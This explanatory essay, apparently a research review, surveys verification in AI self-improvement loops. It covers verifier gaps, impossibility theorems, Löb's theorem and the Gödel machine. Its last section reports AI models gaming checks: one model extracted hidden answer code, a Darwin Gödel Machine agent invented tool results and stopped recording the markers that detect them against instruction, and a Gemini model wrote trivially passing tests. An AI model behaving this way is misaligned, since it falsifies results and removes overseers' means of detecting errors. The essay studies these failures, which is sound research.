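The trivia result makes sense if a model that has never learned a fact can't recognise it either. The sudoku result is harder to explain, because sudoku is easier to check than to solve. A few lines of code could check these small 4 × 4 puzzles without error, but only the largest models gained anything from checking their own solutions. For the 72-billion-parameter model, filtering raised accuracy from 9% to 26%. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics during training but very little checked sudoku, though they describe this as a post-hoc explanation. Either way, a particular LLM may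 be unable to check solutions that are easy to check in principle.

They also paired different models as generator and verifier. The gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. A small model checking a larger one did not always produce a positive gap. So a weak check can support a much stronger solver when the check is a reliable procedure, but a weak LLM verifier may add nothing.

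Repeating the process stopped helping. When models from 7 to 72 billion parameters trained on their own accepted answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. The trained models were more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers and so learned to stop giving them.

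Part of the apparent improvement also came from formatting rather than checking. Training taught the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models to put their answers in the format the benchmark required, so their accuracy rose by more than the gap could account for.

The finding on trivia needs a qualification, because a factual gap does exist while a model has seen a fact only a few times. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish this gap from computational gaps, as in sudoku, and aesthetic gaps, as when someone recognises great prose but can't write it. They taught open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. Every model family learned to confirm a fact before it could recall it. Flagship models from OpenAI and Google showed the same pattern on old share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers.

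These findings probably don't contradict the earlier result. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether a model could judge someone else's answers, while Song and colleagues tested whether it could judge its own. A model presumably already finds its own wrong answers plausible.

Davidson and colleagues also found that models retrained on a changed fact gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. An LLM grader with this flaw would accept the outdated answer every time, so more rounds of grading wouldn't average the error out.

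### How well do newer models choose between their own answers?

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested the same question with newer models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are all whole numbers. Each model produced eight solutions per problem and then chose one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution on 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one on only 41.9%, so on 11 of the 86 problems it chose a wrong solution despite having produced a correct one.

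Jain calls this a structural ceiling on self-improvement with a single model, which is a stronger claim than the results support. GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, which implies that a single attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and that the model's own judgment still added about seven points. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. These figures describe a choice between finished answers. A training loop could use even a modest advantage over many rounds, although the rapid fading that Song and colleagues saw suggests that the advantage wouldn't last long.

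Jain also tried outside verifiers. A stronger model from another family raised the score by 3.5 points (three problems), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). These changes are too small to prove much on their own, but they agree with the results from the much larger set of generator-verifier pairs that Song and colleagues tested.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) suggests that a verifier's independence matters as well as its strength. Using a single model to rate each candidate solution from 0 to 10 captured almost none of the possible gain from selection, and it made results worse on some benchmarks. Having other models vote worked better. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the vote across models reached 56.7% in the best case, compared with 36.7% for taking the generator's most common answer. The size of this gain is uncertain because it amounts to only six problems, but the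 vote also did better on the other benchmarks.

The likely reason is that different models make different mistakes, so some of the errors cancel out. When a model grades itself, the misunderstanding that led to a wrong answer can also lead the model to approve it. Chen and colleagues' survey cites Tan and colleagues' diagnosis that training a model on its own confidence over-rewards the mistakes it is most sure about.

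A model's ability to judge its own work also doesn't automatically keep up as it gets better at solving problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked both abilities through training and found that better generation did not bring a corresponding improvement in self-verification, even on the same task. If so, a solver trained alone will tend to improve faster than its grader. An obvious response is to train the grader too.

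### Self-trained verification

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, start from the observation that a model can often find the flaw in a solution if it also sees a correct one. Comparing two solutions is easier than working out from scratch where an argument goes wrong. Their method turns this difference into training data:

1. A generator attempts a problem.
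2. A "teacher" verifier sees the attempt and a reference solution, and writes a verdict and feedback.
3. A "student" verifier, which is the same model without the reference solution, learns to give the responses that the teacher would give.
4. The student also earns a reward whenever its verdict is correct.

After training, the student works without reference solutions. It reads an attempt and either accepts it or explains what is wrong. If it finds a problem, the generator revises the attempt and the student checks it again, for up to 20 rounds.

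Wu and Raghunathan tested this on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time. On the easier of their two sets, the loop reached 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, scored 17.8% without any verifier.

With the same training, a smaller verifier of 4 billion parameters brought the 8-billion-parameter generator to 26.4%, almost as high as a verifier of the generator's own size did. Before training, the small verifier was no better than the generator at judging the generator's work. This is good evidence that weak LLM verifiers fail partly because of their training, not just their size.

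The gain came from better comments as well as better verdicts. In another test, Wu and Raghunathan supplied the correct verdict in every round and varied only the comments. Comments from the untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution was wrong, and comments from the trained verifier added another 3.2. A verifier that explains its rejections therefore helps the solver find answers that it wouldn't otherwise have found. The ceiling argument leaves out this effect because it treats a verifier as something that only accepts, rejects or scores.

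Their experiment most relevant to the ceiling argument began with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded matching the known final answer. They then continued training it inside the loop, with the trained verifier commenting on its attempts. Its first-attempt accuracy, with no verifier present, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier set and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder one. The same amount of extra ordinary training brought no gain.

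Both kinds of training rewarded a correct final answer, which means that check did not cause the earlier plateau. The generator had run out of correct answers it could find unaided, and the feedback helped it find more. So when a loop levels off, the verifier may not be the cause.

The method still depends on trusted answers, because it needs reference solutions to train the verifier and the correct final answer to every problem to train the generator. Wu and Raghunathan tested how much the reference solutions mattered by letting the generator comment on its own attempts instead. The table gives average accuracy over the two sets of problems.

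| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, at its plateau | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Further training with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Further training with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the gain remained without reference solutions. But the rewards still came from known answers, so none of these experiments shows a model improving on problems that nobody has solved. Chen and colleagues' survey says the most consequential open question in this area is whether training a verifier on its own output escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere. Here the answer key prevents circularity. The results also come from one family of models and a single round of training the generator against the trained verifier, so it is unclear whether further rounds would add anything.

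### Should engineers strengthen the verifier first?

Chojecki offers a mathematical argument about what makes a self-improvement loop work, and draws practical advice from it: when training levels off, "strengthen the verifier, not the generator." The argument rests on what he calls the variance inequality. An update to the system improves it on average if

ρ > (ηL/2) × (ρ² + 1/SNR_G + 1/SNR_V)

ρ measures how well the verifier's score lines up with true quality. η is the size of the update, and L is a bound on how sharply quality can curve as the system changes. SNR_G and SNR_V are signal-to-noise ratios for the generator and the verifier, so a high value means little random error. In words, the useful part of the update has to outweigh the damage done by random error.

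Suppose ρ = 1, ηL/2 = 0.1, and both signal-to-noise ratios are 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.1 × (1 + 5 + 5) = 1.1, so the condition fails. Removing all the noise from either the verifier or the generator alone would lower the right-hand side to 0.6, and the condition would hold. Halving the update size instead would lower it to 0.55.

The inequality treats the generator and the verifier alike, as Chojecki acknowledges, so his advice to start with the verifier doesn't follow from it. He argues on practical grounds that generators are noisy by nature because they have to explore, whereas engineers can often make a verifier more reliable by running code, using a proof checker or averaging several judges. This is a plausible claim about how hard each one is to improve. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, a better verifier helped where more of the same training did not, which fits the advice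 but doesn't test the inequality.

A bigger problem is that the proof assumes the verifier's systematic bias is negligible and its random errors are unrelated to the generator's. Repeated false accepts are a systematic bias, so the proof excludes the errors that create a ceiling. For random errors, the inequality is consistent with Rad and colleagues' result that they only slow learning, because a small enough update always satisfies the condition as long as ρ is positive.

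Chojecki counts unit tests, proof checkers and the rules of Go among his nearly noise-free verifiers. The four leap-year tests from earlier are noise-free because they give the same result every time, but they still pass a function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year.

Chojecki also applies the inequality to models that grade themselves, and concludes that they will rarely keep improving. This fits the evidence, but the assumption that the generator's and verifier's errors are unrelated is least believable here, since the same model makes both. He notes elsewhere in the paper that such a verifier inherits the generator's blind spots. He supports the framework with proofs and by describing existing systems in its terms, and he proposes a way to measure a system's rate of improvement, but none of this tests the inequality experimentally.

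### What training against a biased verifier converges to

The theory by Yi and colleagues covers what the variance inequality leaves out. In their linear-regression loop from earlier, the model ends up at the verifier's estimate *c*, which they call its knowledge centre. The proof works by showing that each round pulls the model closer to it:

expected squared distance from c after k rounds ≤ q^(2k) × expected squared distance at the start + sampling noise

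The factor *q* is less than 1, and the sampling noise disappears if the amount of verified data keeps growing. If *q* were 0.8 and the verifier's estimate were 11, a model that started at 14 would be at about 11.3 after ten rounds. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the model towards any particular value.

This result describes a limit, but it also explains how a solver can learn new things from a verifier. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then repeatedly retrained it on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. The verifier was trained on 60,000 real images. After 40 rounds, the generator's best error score was 21.2 (lower is better), not far from the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. The first generator's only information about the extra images came from which of its own images the verifier kept. With verifiers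 trained on fewer real images, the generator plateaued earlier or got worse.

The rules of Go contain no strategy, but they define winning, and the best possible play follows from that definition even though nobody could work it out by reading the rules. A solver that converges to everything the rules imply can therefore go far beyond any existing player. In the regression model, the verifier holds only an estimate of the answer, so an error in the estimate becomes an error in the solver. For the same reason, a solver that converges to a grader's opinion of good play will probably stop near the grader's level.

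### Ranking the signals

The ranking of evaluators in Chen and colleagues' survey, which came up earlier, has four levels.

| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | proof checkers, type systems | applies to few tasks |
| Execution | tests, compilers, benchmarks | incomplete, so wrong work can pass |
| Learned judges | reward models, LLM graders | limited by the judge's own competence |
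| The model's own signals | confidence, agreement between its answers | easiest to game |

Signals become less reliable from the top level to the bottom, but they can cover a wider range of tasks. Chen and colleagues call the link between a signal's level and the strength of self-improvement a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". They don't assign numbers to the levels or compare them on the same task.

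The Mirror Loop study, one of the experiments in the survey, illustrates the bottom of the ranking. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside information. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round was enough to make them produce more new content again.

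The ranking also doesn't account for whether the objective is right, so a proof of the wrong statement still counts as the strongest kind of evidence. A verifier's level is also a poor predictor of how well it will check a particular piece of work. An LLM grader that has learned the rule for century years ranks one level below the four leap-year tests, but it could catch the error they miss.

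## What no automatic check can guarantee

An engineer can repair the four leap-year tests by adding century years, and can retrain a grader that keeps passing the same mistake. But *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for programs in general, no amount of such work can produce an automatic verifier that never makes a mistake.

They call the verifier a gate. A gate is a program that receives the current program *p* and a proposed replacement *q*, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects *q*. If J stands for true quality, then:

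- a gate is sound if, whenever it accepts *q*, J(q) > J(p)
- a gate is complete if, whenever J(q) > J(p), it accepts *q*.

A gate is sound if it makes no false accepts and complete if it makes no false rejects. Each property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that no gate can be both sound and complete.

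### A candidate that runs the gate

The proof uses a very crude measure of quality. A program has J = 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it has J = 0. The current program *p* outputs 0, so any program that outputs 1 is an improvement. Now suppose someone claims to have a gate that is both sound and complete. An opponent can write a candidate *q* that does the following:

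1. Run the gate on *p* and *q*.
2. If the gate accepts *q*, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects *q*, output 1.

| Gate's verdict on *q* | Output of *q* | J(q) | Gate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 0 | 0, no better than *p* | false accept |
| reject | 1 | 1, better than *p* | false reject |

The gate is wrong either way. Only the first step is subtle, because *q* must give the gate a copy of its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a *q* exists. Programs that print their own source code rely on the same idea.

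The gate can't simply run *q* and check the output, because *q* begins by running the gate, which would run *q* again, and so on forever, and a gate has to finish. A time limit would make the gate finish, but the gate would then reject a real improvement. Suppose it runs *q* for a million steps and rejects any program that is still running. It rejects *q*, because *q* spends more than a million steps running the gate. After that rejection, *q* outputs 1, which makes it a real improvement.

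The argument works for any measure J that depends only on what a program does, not just the crude one, as long as some program scores higher than another. The candidate then behaves like the worse program if the gate accepts it and like the better one if the gate rejects it.

However, a self-improvement loop only needs to find one improvement, not judge every candidate correctly. Theorem 2 covers this task, which looks easier. A searcher receives the current program and the code of a proposer that generates an endless list of candidates. If the list contains an improvement, the searcher must return one.

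Moser and colleagues construct a proposer that defeats any such searcher, even one that reads the proposer's code. The proposer's list has one special candidate followed by copies of *p*. The special candidate computes which program the searcher would return from this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher would return the special candidate and 1 otherwise. So if the searcher returns the special candidate, it has chosen a program no better than *p*, and if it returns a copy of *p* or nothing, it has missed an improvement.

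### Randomness, secrecy and human judgment

The same limit applies to a gate that flips coins. Suppose a random gate gives the right verdict on every pair of programs with probability at least 2/3. Because it always finishes, only a finite number of coin sequences can occur for any given pair. A deterministic program could run the gate on all of them, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible by Theorem 1.

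Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy may also become less effective, since a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict them. Giving the gate a memory doesn't remove the problem, because a different candidate defeats it in each state.

The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not an automatic procedure. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the loop. But a person can also misjudge a program, so the exemption doesn't show that human review is sound or complete.

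### What time limits restore

Real loops put a time limit on each test. Theorem 3 models this by replacing J with a bounded score, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps. The searcher considers a fixed number of proposals and limits the time for generating each one. It runs the current program, then the proposals in turn, and returns the first proposal that scores higher than the current program. These limits guarantee that the search finishes. With 50 proposals, and limits of one minute for generating a program and one minute for running it, the search takes at most 101 minutes.

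This searcher returns only proposals that raise the bounded score, and it finds one whenever the 50 proposals include one. The trick from the first two theorems no longer works, because a candidate that ran the searcher inside itself would exceed the time limit and score 0. The limits can vary from case to case, provided the searcher can calculate them before it starts.

This guarantee means only that the searcher applies its own scoring rule correctly. Proposition 2 shows that this may do little for true quality. Suppose a program has six tasks. A correct answer always counts towards the true score, but it counts towards the bounded score only if it arrives within the time limit. In the table, "slow" means correct but too late.

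| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
| Update 1 | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 5 |
| Update 2 | fast | fast | slow | slow | wrong | wrong | 2 | 4 |
| Update 3 | fast | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three updates speeds up one task and breaks another. The gate accepts them all because the broken task wasn't earning a point anyway. This drift requires neither self-reference nor an adversarial proposer.

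With a time limit long enough for the slow answers, the four versions would score 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the gate would reject the first update. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit in each round and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. This is sensible, but the same construction, with slower programs, defeats any limit fixed in advance. They leave open how fast drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the re-evaluation schedule.

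The example also assumes that a slow answer is worth as much as a fast one. If users need every answer within the limit, the last version is the best. Users of SICA, a self-editing agent, may well want the faster file editing it developed, but a score measured under its five-minute limit gives little information about problems that take longer.

### How much the impossibility result matters

For gates, Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that if some programs' behaviour has a certain property and others' doesn't, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has that property. Being better than *p* is such a property. Moser and colleagues present the formal model as their main contribution, along with the explicit bad candidate, the extension to search and the drift example. They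 also wrote a version of Theorems 1 to 3 for the proof checker Lean, so a mathematical error is unlikely.

It is less clear how far the theorems apply to real loops. They are worst-case results, so they show that every gate fails on some candidate, but not how often an ordinary proposer would produce one. Moser and colleagues say that their results don't rule out self-improvement, or useful gates for restricted kinds of programs.

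The theorems don't prove that a fixed verifier sets a ceiling, either. Suppose a cautious gate misses an improvement by rejecting *q*, which just runs the gate and then outputs 1. The same gate could accept a one-line program that outputs 1, and the loop would reach the highest possible quality on this measure. A false reject creates a ceiling only if the gate also rejects every other program of the same quality, and Theorem 1 doesn't show that it must.

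### The Gödel machine

One way to make a gate sound is to require a proof that each change is an improvement. If the proof system proves only true statements, the gate makes no false accepts, but it will miss infinitely many improvements. Running *q* is enough to show that it outputs 1, but showing that *p* never outputs 1 may require a proof that *p* runs forever. A computer could list every change the gate accepts by working through all possible proofs. No computer can list all the true improvements and nothing else, so the gate cannot accept them all.

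The Gödel machine, mentioned earlier, is a design of this kind. As Schmidhuber describes it in *Gödel Machines* (2003), it starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, its own initial code, the rewards and costs, and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also define the utility that it should maximise, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime:

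utility now = E[r(now) + r(next step) + … + r(last step)]

The proof searcher generates a possible rewrite of the code and looks for a proof that running the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone would let the search continue, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore describes each change as globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial search method.

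The formal goal may differ from the intended one, as with the leap-year proof. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If the machine found a way to make its surroundings send those bits without doing anything useful, it could validly prove that rewriting itself to do so was an improvement.

Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, but argues that this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much without a proof either. His argument is hard to reconcile with the fact that engineers routinely accept changes based on test results, as did the coding agents described earlier. A Gödel machine could use such evidence only if its axioms specified what test results imply about future reward.

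### Why a formal system cannot prove its own consistency

Since a Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher, it could in principle adopt a stronger verifier, one that accepts proofs the old one would reject. For a general guarantee, the old verifier would have to accept a proof that the new one never accepts a false statement, but a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 prevents this.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, since a system can prove false statements without contradicting itself. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, states Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as the claim that no reasonable theory proves its own consistency. A theory is "reasonable"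 here if it is consistent, a computer can list its axioms, and it includes a modest amount of arithmetic.

The main steps of the argument for such a system T are:

1. Gödel constructed an arithmetical sentence G that is equivalent to "T has no proof of G".
2. If T proved G, a computer could check the proof, so T could also prove that a proof of G exists. That contradicts G, so T would be inconsistent.
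3. It follows that if T is consistent, T has no proof of G, and G is true.
4. T is strong enough to carry out this reasoning, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G".
5. If T also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

A system's proof of its own consistency wouldn't be reassuring anyway. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

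### Adding consistency as an axiom

Someone who trusts T can add its consistency as a new axiom. In 1939, Alan Turing studied what happens when this step is repeated. With Con(T) for "T is consistent", the sequence begins:

T₀ = T

T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀)

T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁)

T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent but can't prove its own consistency. T₂ proves that T₁ is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency either. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) explains that each system is strictly stronger than the one before, provided that T doesn't prove certain simple false statements.

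Adding the axiom Con(T), which states that a system T is consistent, can produce a contradiction even when T is consistent. For example, let T be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent because PA can't refute the added axiom. But Con(T) implies that PA is consistent too, which contradicts that axiom. The decision to add Con(T) therefore needs some support from outside T.

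Turing carried the sequence beyond all the finite stages. The system T_ω combines the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and the next system adds the axiom that T_ω is consistent. He proved that if every whole number has some property that a computer can check for each number, then some version of this next system proves that every whole number has it.

However, the consistency of an infinite set of axioms can be stated in many ways, because someone has to choose a description of the set. A simplified form of the trick describes the axioms as "those of PA, plus 0 = 1 if Fermat's last theorem has a counterexample". Since Fermat's last theorem is true, these are just the axioms of PA. The consistency of the system under this description implies that there is no counterexample. But nobody could know that the description adds nothing to PA without already knowing that Fermat's last theorem is true.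 Walsh quotes Turing as saying that the result is "of no value".

Turing also considered adding, for each statement A, the axiom "if T proves A, then A". He conjectured that repeating this step would eventually yield every truth of arithmetic. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) recounts that Solomon Feferman refuted this conjecture in 1962 but proved that a stronger kind of axiom works: "for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)". His proof again relies on non-standard descriptions of the axioms. A system can therefore reach any truth of arithmetic by repeatedly adding the assumption that what it proves is true, but only if somebody chooses the right descriptions, and the system has no general way to find them.

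### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what these limits mean for an AI system that builds or becomes its own successor. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a simple case. A machine is allowed to take some action once it has proved a statement A. To save time, it builds an assistant that reasons with the same axioms, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that A is provable, but it can't conclude from this that A is true. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it knows in advance that the proof will be correct.

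The reason is Löb's theorem: if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system like T can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A" but doesn't prove A. Then T plus the axiom "not A" is consistent. This larger system proves that T doesn't prove A, since A is false, and therefore that T plus "not A" is consistent. It thus proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem. So T can prove in advance that its proofs of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove that statement.

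In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) worked out the consequences for an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a safe default action. An untrusted component suggests other actions, each with a proof that it is at least as good as the default, and the agent takes a suggested action only if its proof is valid.

Suppose the suggestion is to switch to a new version of the agent with the same design. To approve it, the agent must prove that the new version will do at least as well as that version's default action would. The new version will either take its default action or have a proof that its chosen action is at least as good as the default. But the agent must also infer from the existence of that proof that the action really is at least as good, and Löb's theorem rules out this inference if both versions use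 the same axioms. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents the agent from approving even some obviously safe rewrites by this argument.

Simply giving the agent an axiom that its own proofs are reliable makes its axioms inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is to press a button at some point. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that some later version will. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none ever presses the button. An agent that can't trust its successor's proofs can't conclude that waiting will meet the goal, so it presses the button.

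One possible way around the obstacle is to give the agent a chain of systems, each able to prove that the next weaker one is reliable. An agent that starts with system 7 can approve a successor that uses system 6, and so on down to system 0, so it can make only seven rewrites. Each rewrite also weakens the verifier, which the agent is supposed to strengthen.

Fallenstein and Soares also discuss a more promising result, an endless sequence of sound systems in which each can trust the next. Each rewrite moves up the sequence, so an agent can approve rewrites indefinitely. However, this trust covers only a restricted class of statements, such as "at every future time, the AI has not destroyed the world", where a computer could check the condition for any given time.

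### Replies to the obstacle

Weaver's solution requires the designers to let the machine act on statements it has shown only to be assertible, meaning that they have a perfect rational justification. In his system, every true statement is assertible, but the system has no axiom that lets it infer "A" from "A is assertible". Leaving out that axiom lets the system prove all its own theorems assertible without contradicting itself. Weaver's proof that acting on assertible statements is safe assumes that the original axioms are sound, so some of the trust still comes from outside the system.

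*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post, proposes a relative standard. An agent accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor won't fail in fewer steps than the agent would. An exact copy meets this standard. If the agent is safe for one step, its successor is too, which makes the agent safe for two steps, and so on. This argument also assumes that arithmetic is sound, but the agent doesn't have to prove that. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes a third approach and weakens the logic. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two alternatives that don't.

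It is unclear whether these problems matter for systems that don't use proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning. It argues that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical estimate, because the proof depends on assumed probabilities. This is a good objection to treating a Gödel machine's proofs as certain. But Fallenstein and Soares defend formal logic as a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code, and note that an earlier attempt to avoid the obstacle with probabilities ran into the procrastination paradox.

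Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, are more optimistic about probabilistic reasoning. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it, and sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself. In their simplest result, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, so it never has to trust a later version that makes its own decisions. A second result lets the agent decide case by case, but relies on an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable", that the agent never faces certain problems of coordinating with itself. Even if that assumption held, the result would show only that the agent has no reason to modify itself, not whether it could safely adopt a stronger verifier.

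Test suites avoid part of this difficulty. A stronger formal system proves more, so a gate that uses it accepts more changes and may wrongly accept some of them. But if a program has to pass every test, a longer suite accepts nothing that the shorter one rejected. A coding agent can therefore add a test without first proving that the test is right, and the only new errors will be false rejects. This no longer holds if the agent can also delete or rewrite old tests. It also fails if the loop ranks programs by the share of tests they pass, because a wrong test can then put a worse program ahead of a better one.

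## Why improving a check invites gaming

Adding tests can close gaps in a suite. But if the self-improvement loop writes those tests itself, the rewards that shape its programs can also shape its tests, which creates a new opportunity for gaming.

### Three routes to an undeserved score

A proposer can submit work that exploits a gap in the check. The leap-year function without the century rule passed by accident, because none of its four tests covered a century year that isn't a leap year, such as 1900. Capable models also find gaps on purpose. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent harness. On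 one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

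Counting gamed attempts as successes makes them false accepts. METR usually counts them as failures, but this could underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider the figure from any of these three methods robust.

Another route is to alter the check or the records it relies on, as Zhang and colleagues observed in their side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The underlying model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything. The researchers wanted agents that didn't do this, so their harness recorded a marker whenever a tool really ran. The verifier then looked for copies of these markers in the model's own text, which meant that the model had invented a tool call.

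Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 150 rounds and scored each agent on three tasks, with a maximum score of 2. One agent reached 1.67 without gaming the verifier, partly by removing invented tool calls from its output. Another scored 2 after two modifications, but it had stopped recording the markers that the verifier used to detect invented tool calls, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls without being caught. The agents couldn't see the verifier's code during this run. The researchers report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible, but they don't give rates.

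A proposer can also influence which new checks get written. The finished program may then pass every test without exploiting a bug or altering a record, because the tests were easy from the start. The proposer has this influence only when the verifier adds its own tests.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this kind of gaming with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Training rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. Across ten training runs with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model earned high rewards but scored poorly on better tests it hadn't written. It had learned to write tests that all had the same right answer.

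In the leap-year example, such a suite might test only the years 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025. None of these is a leap year, so a function that always answers "not leap" passes. Checking each test separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because every recorded answer is right.

Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive by rewarding the test-writing step according to how useful an overseer predicted the tests would be, rather than how well the later program scored. The model trained this way earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary one but did much better on the independent tests. The method can't prevent gaming within a single step, such as misleading the overseer about the tests. It may also stop a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems.

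### What should a test writer be rewarded for?

Suppose one model writes programs and another writes tests. If the test writer earns a reward when the program passes, its easiest strategy is to write tests that run the program but check nothing. If it earns a reward when the program fails, it can write a test that wrongly expects 2023 to be a leap year, or one that requires 2023 to be both a leap year and an ordinary one. Neither reward favours a useful test, such as one that checks that 1900 is not a leap year, over these alternatives.

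A better reward gives credit for failures only when the test is correct. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two models with opposing goals in roughly this way. They ran every new test on a known correct program and replaced any wrong expected answer with that program's output. The test-writing model's reward combined the share of valid tests with a measure of how hard the tests were to pass.

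Wang and colleagues found that the test writer needed to be rewarded for both validity and difficulty. When they rewarded only validity, it ended up writing trivial tests. When they rewarded only difficulty, training became unstable, and the test writer scored 3.94 on a combined measure of correctness and ability to catch bugs, compared with 7.14 when the two rewards had equal weight. The known correct program was already fixing wrong answers, so training did little to teach the test writer the right ones. These results come from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters.

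If a single model writes both the program and the tests, and can see the program while writing the tests, it can choose tests that the program already passes. The reward for passing can offset the penalty for weak tests. Hiding the program from the test writer is a common precaution, but it prevents the test writer from targeting that program's weaknesses. With two separate models, hiding the program lowered the trained coder's average score from 57.0% to 55.0%.

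### When the code and the tests contain the same mistake

Better rewards can't remove a misunderstanding that affects both the program and its tests. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will write a faulty function, and if it tests 1900, its test will wrongly expect a leap year. The program then passes without any attempt to cheat. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a similar case involving a bug fix in Django, a Python web framework. The correct tests checked two places in the code, while the model's own tests checked only one and passed its wrong fix.

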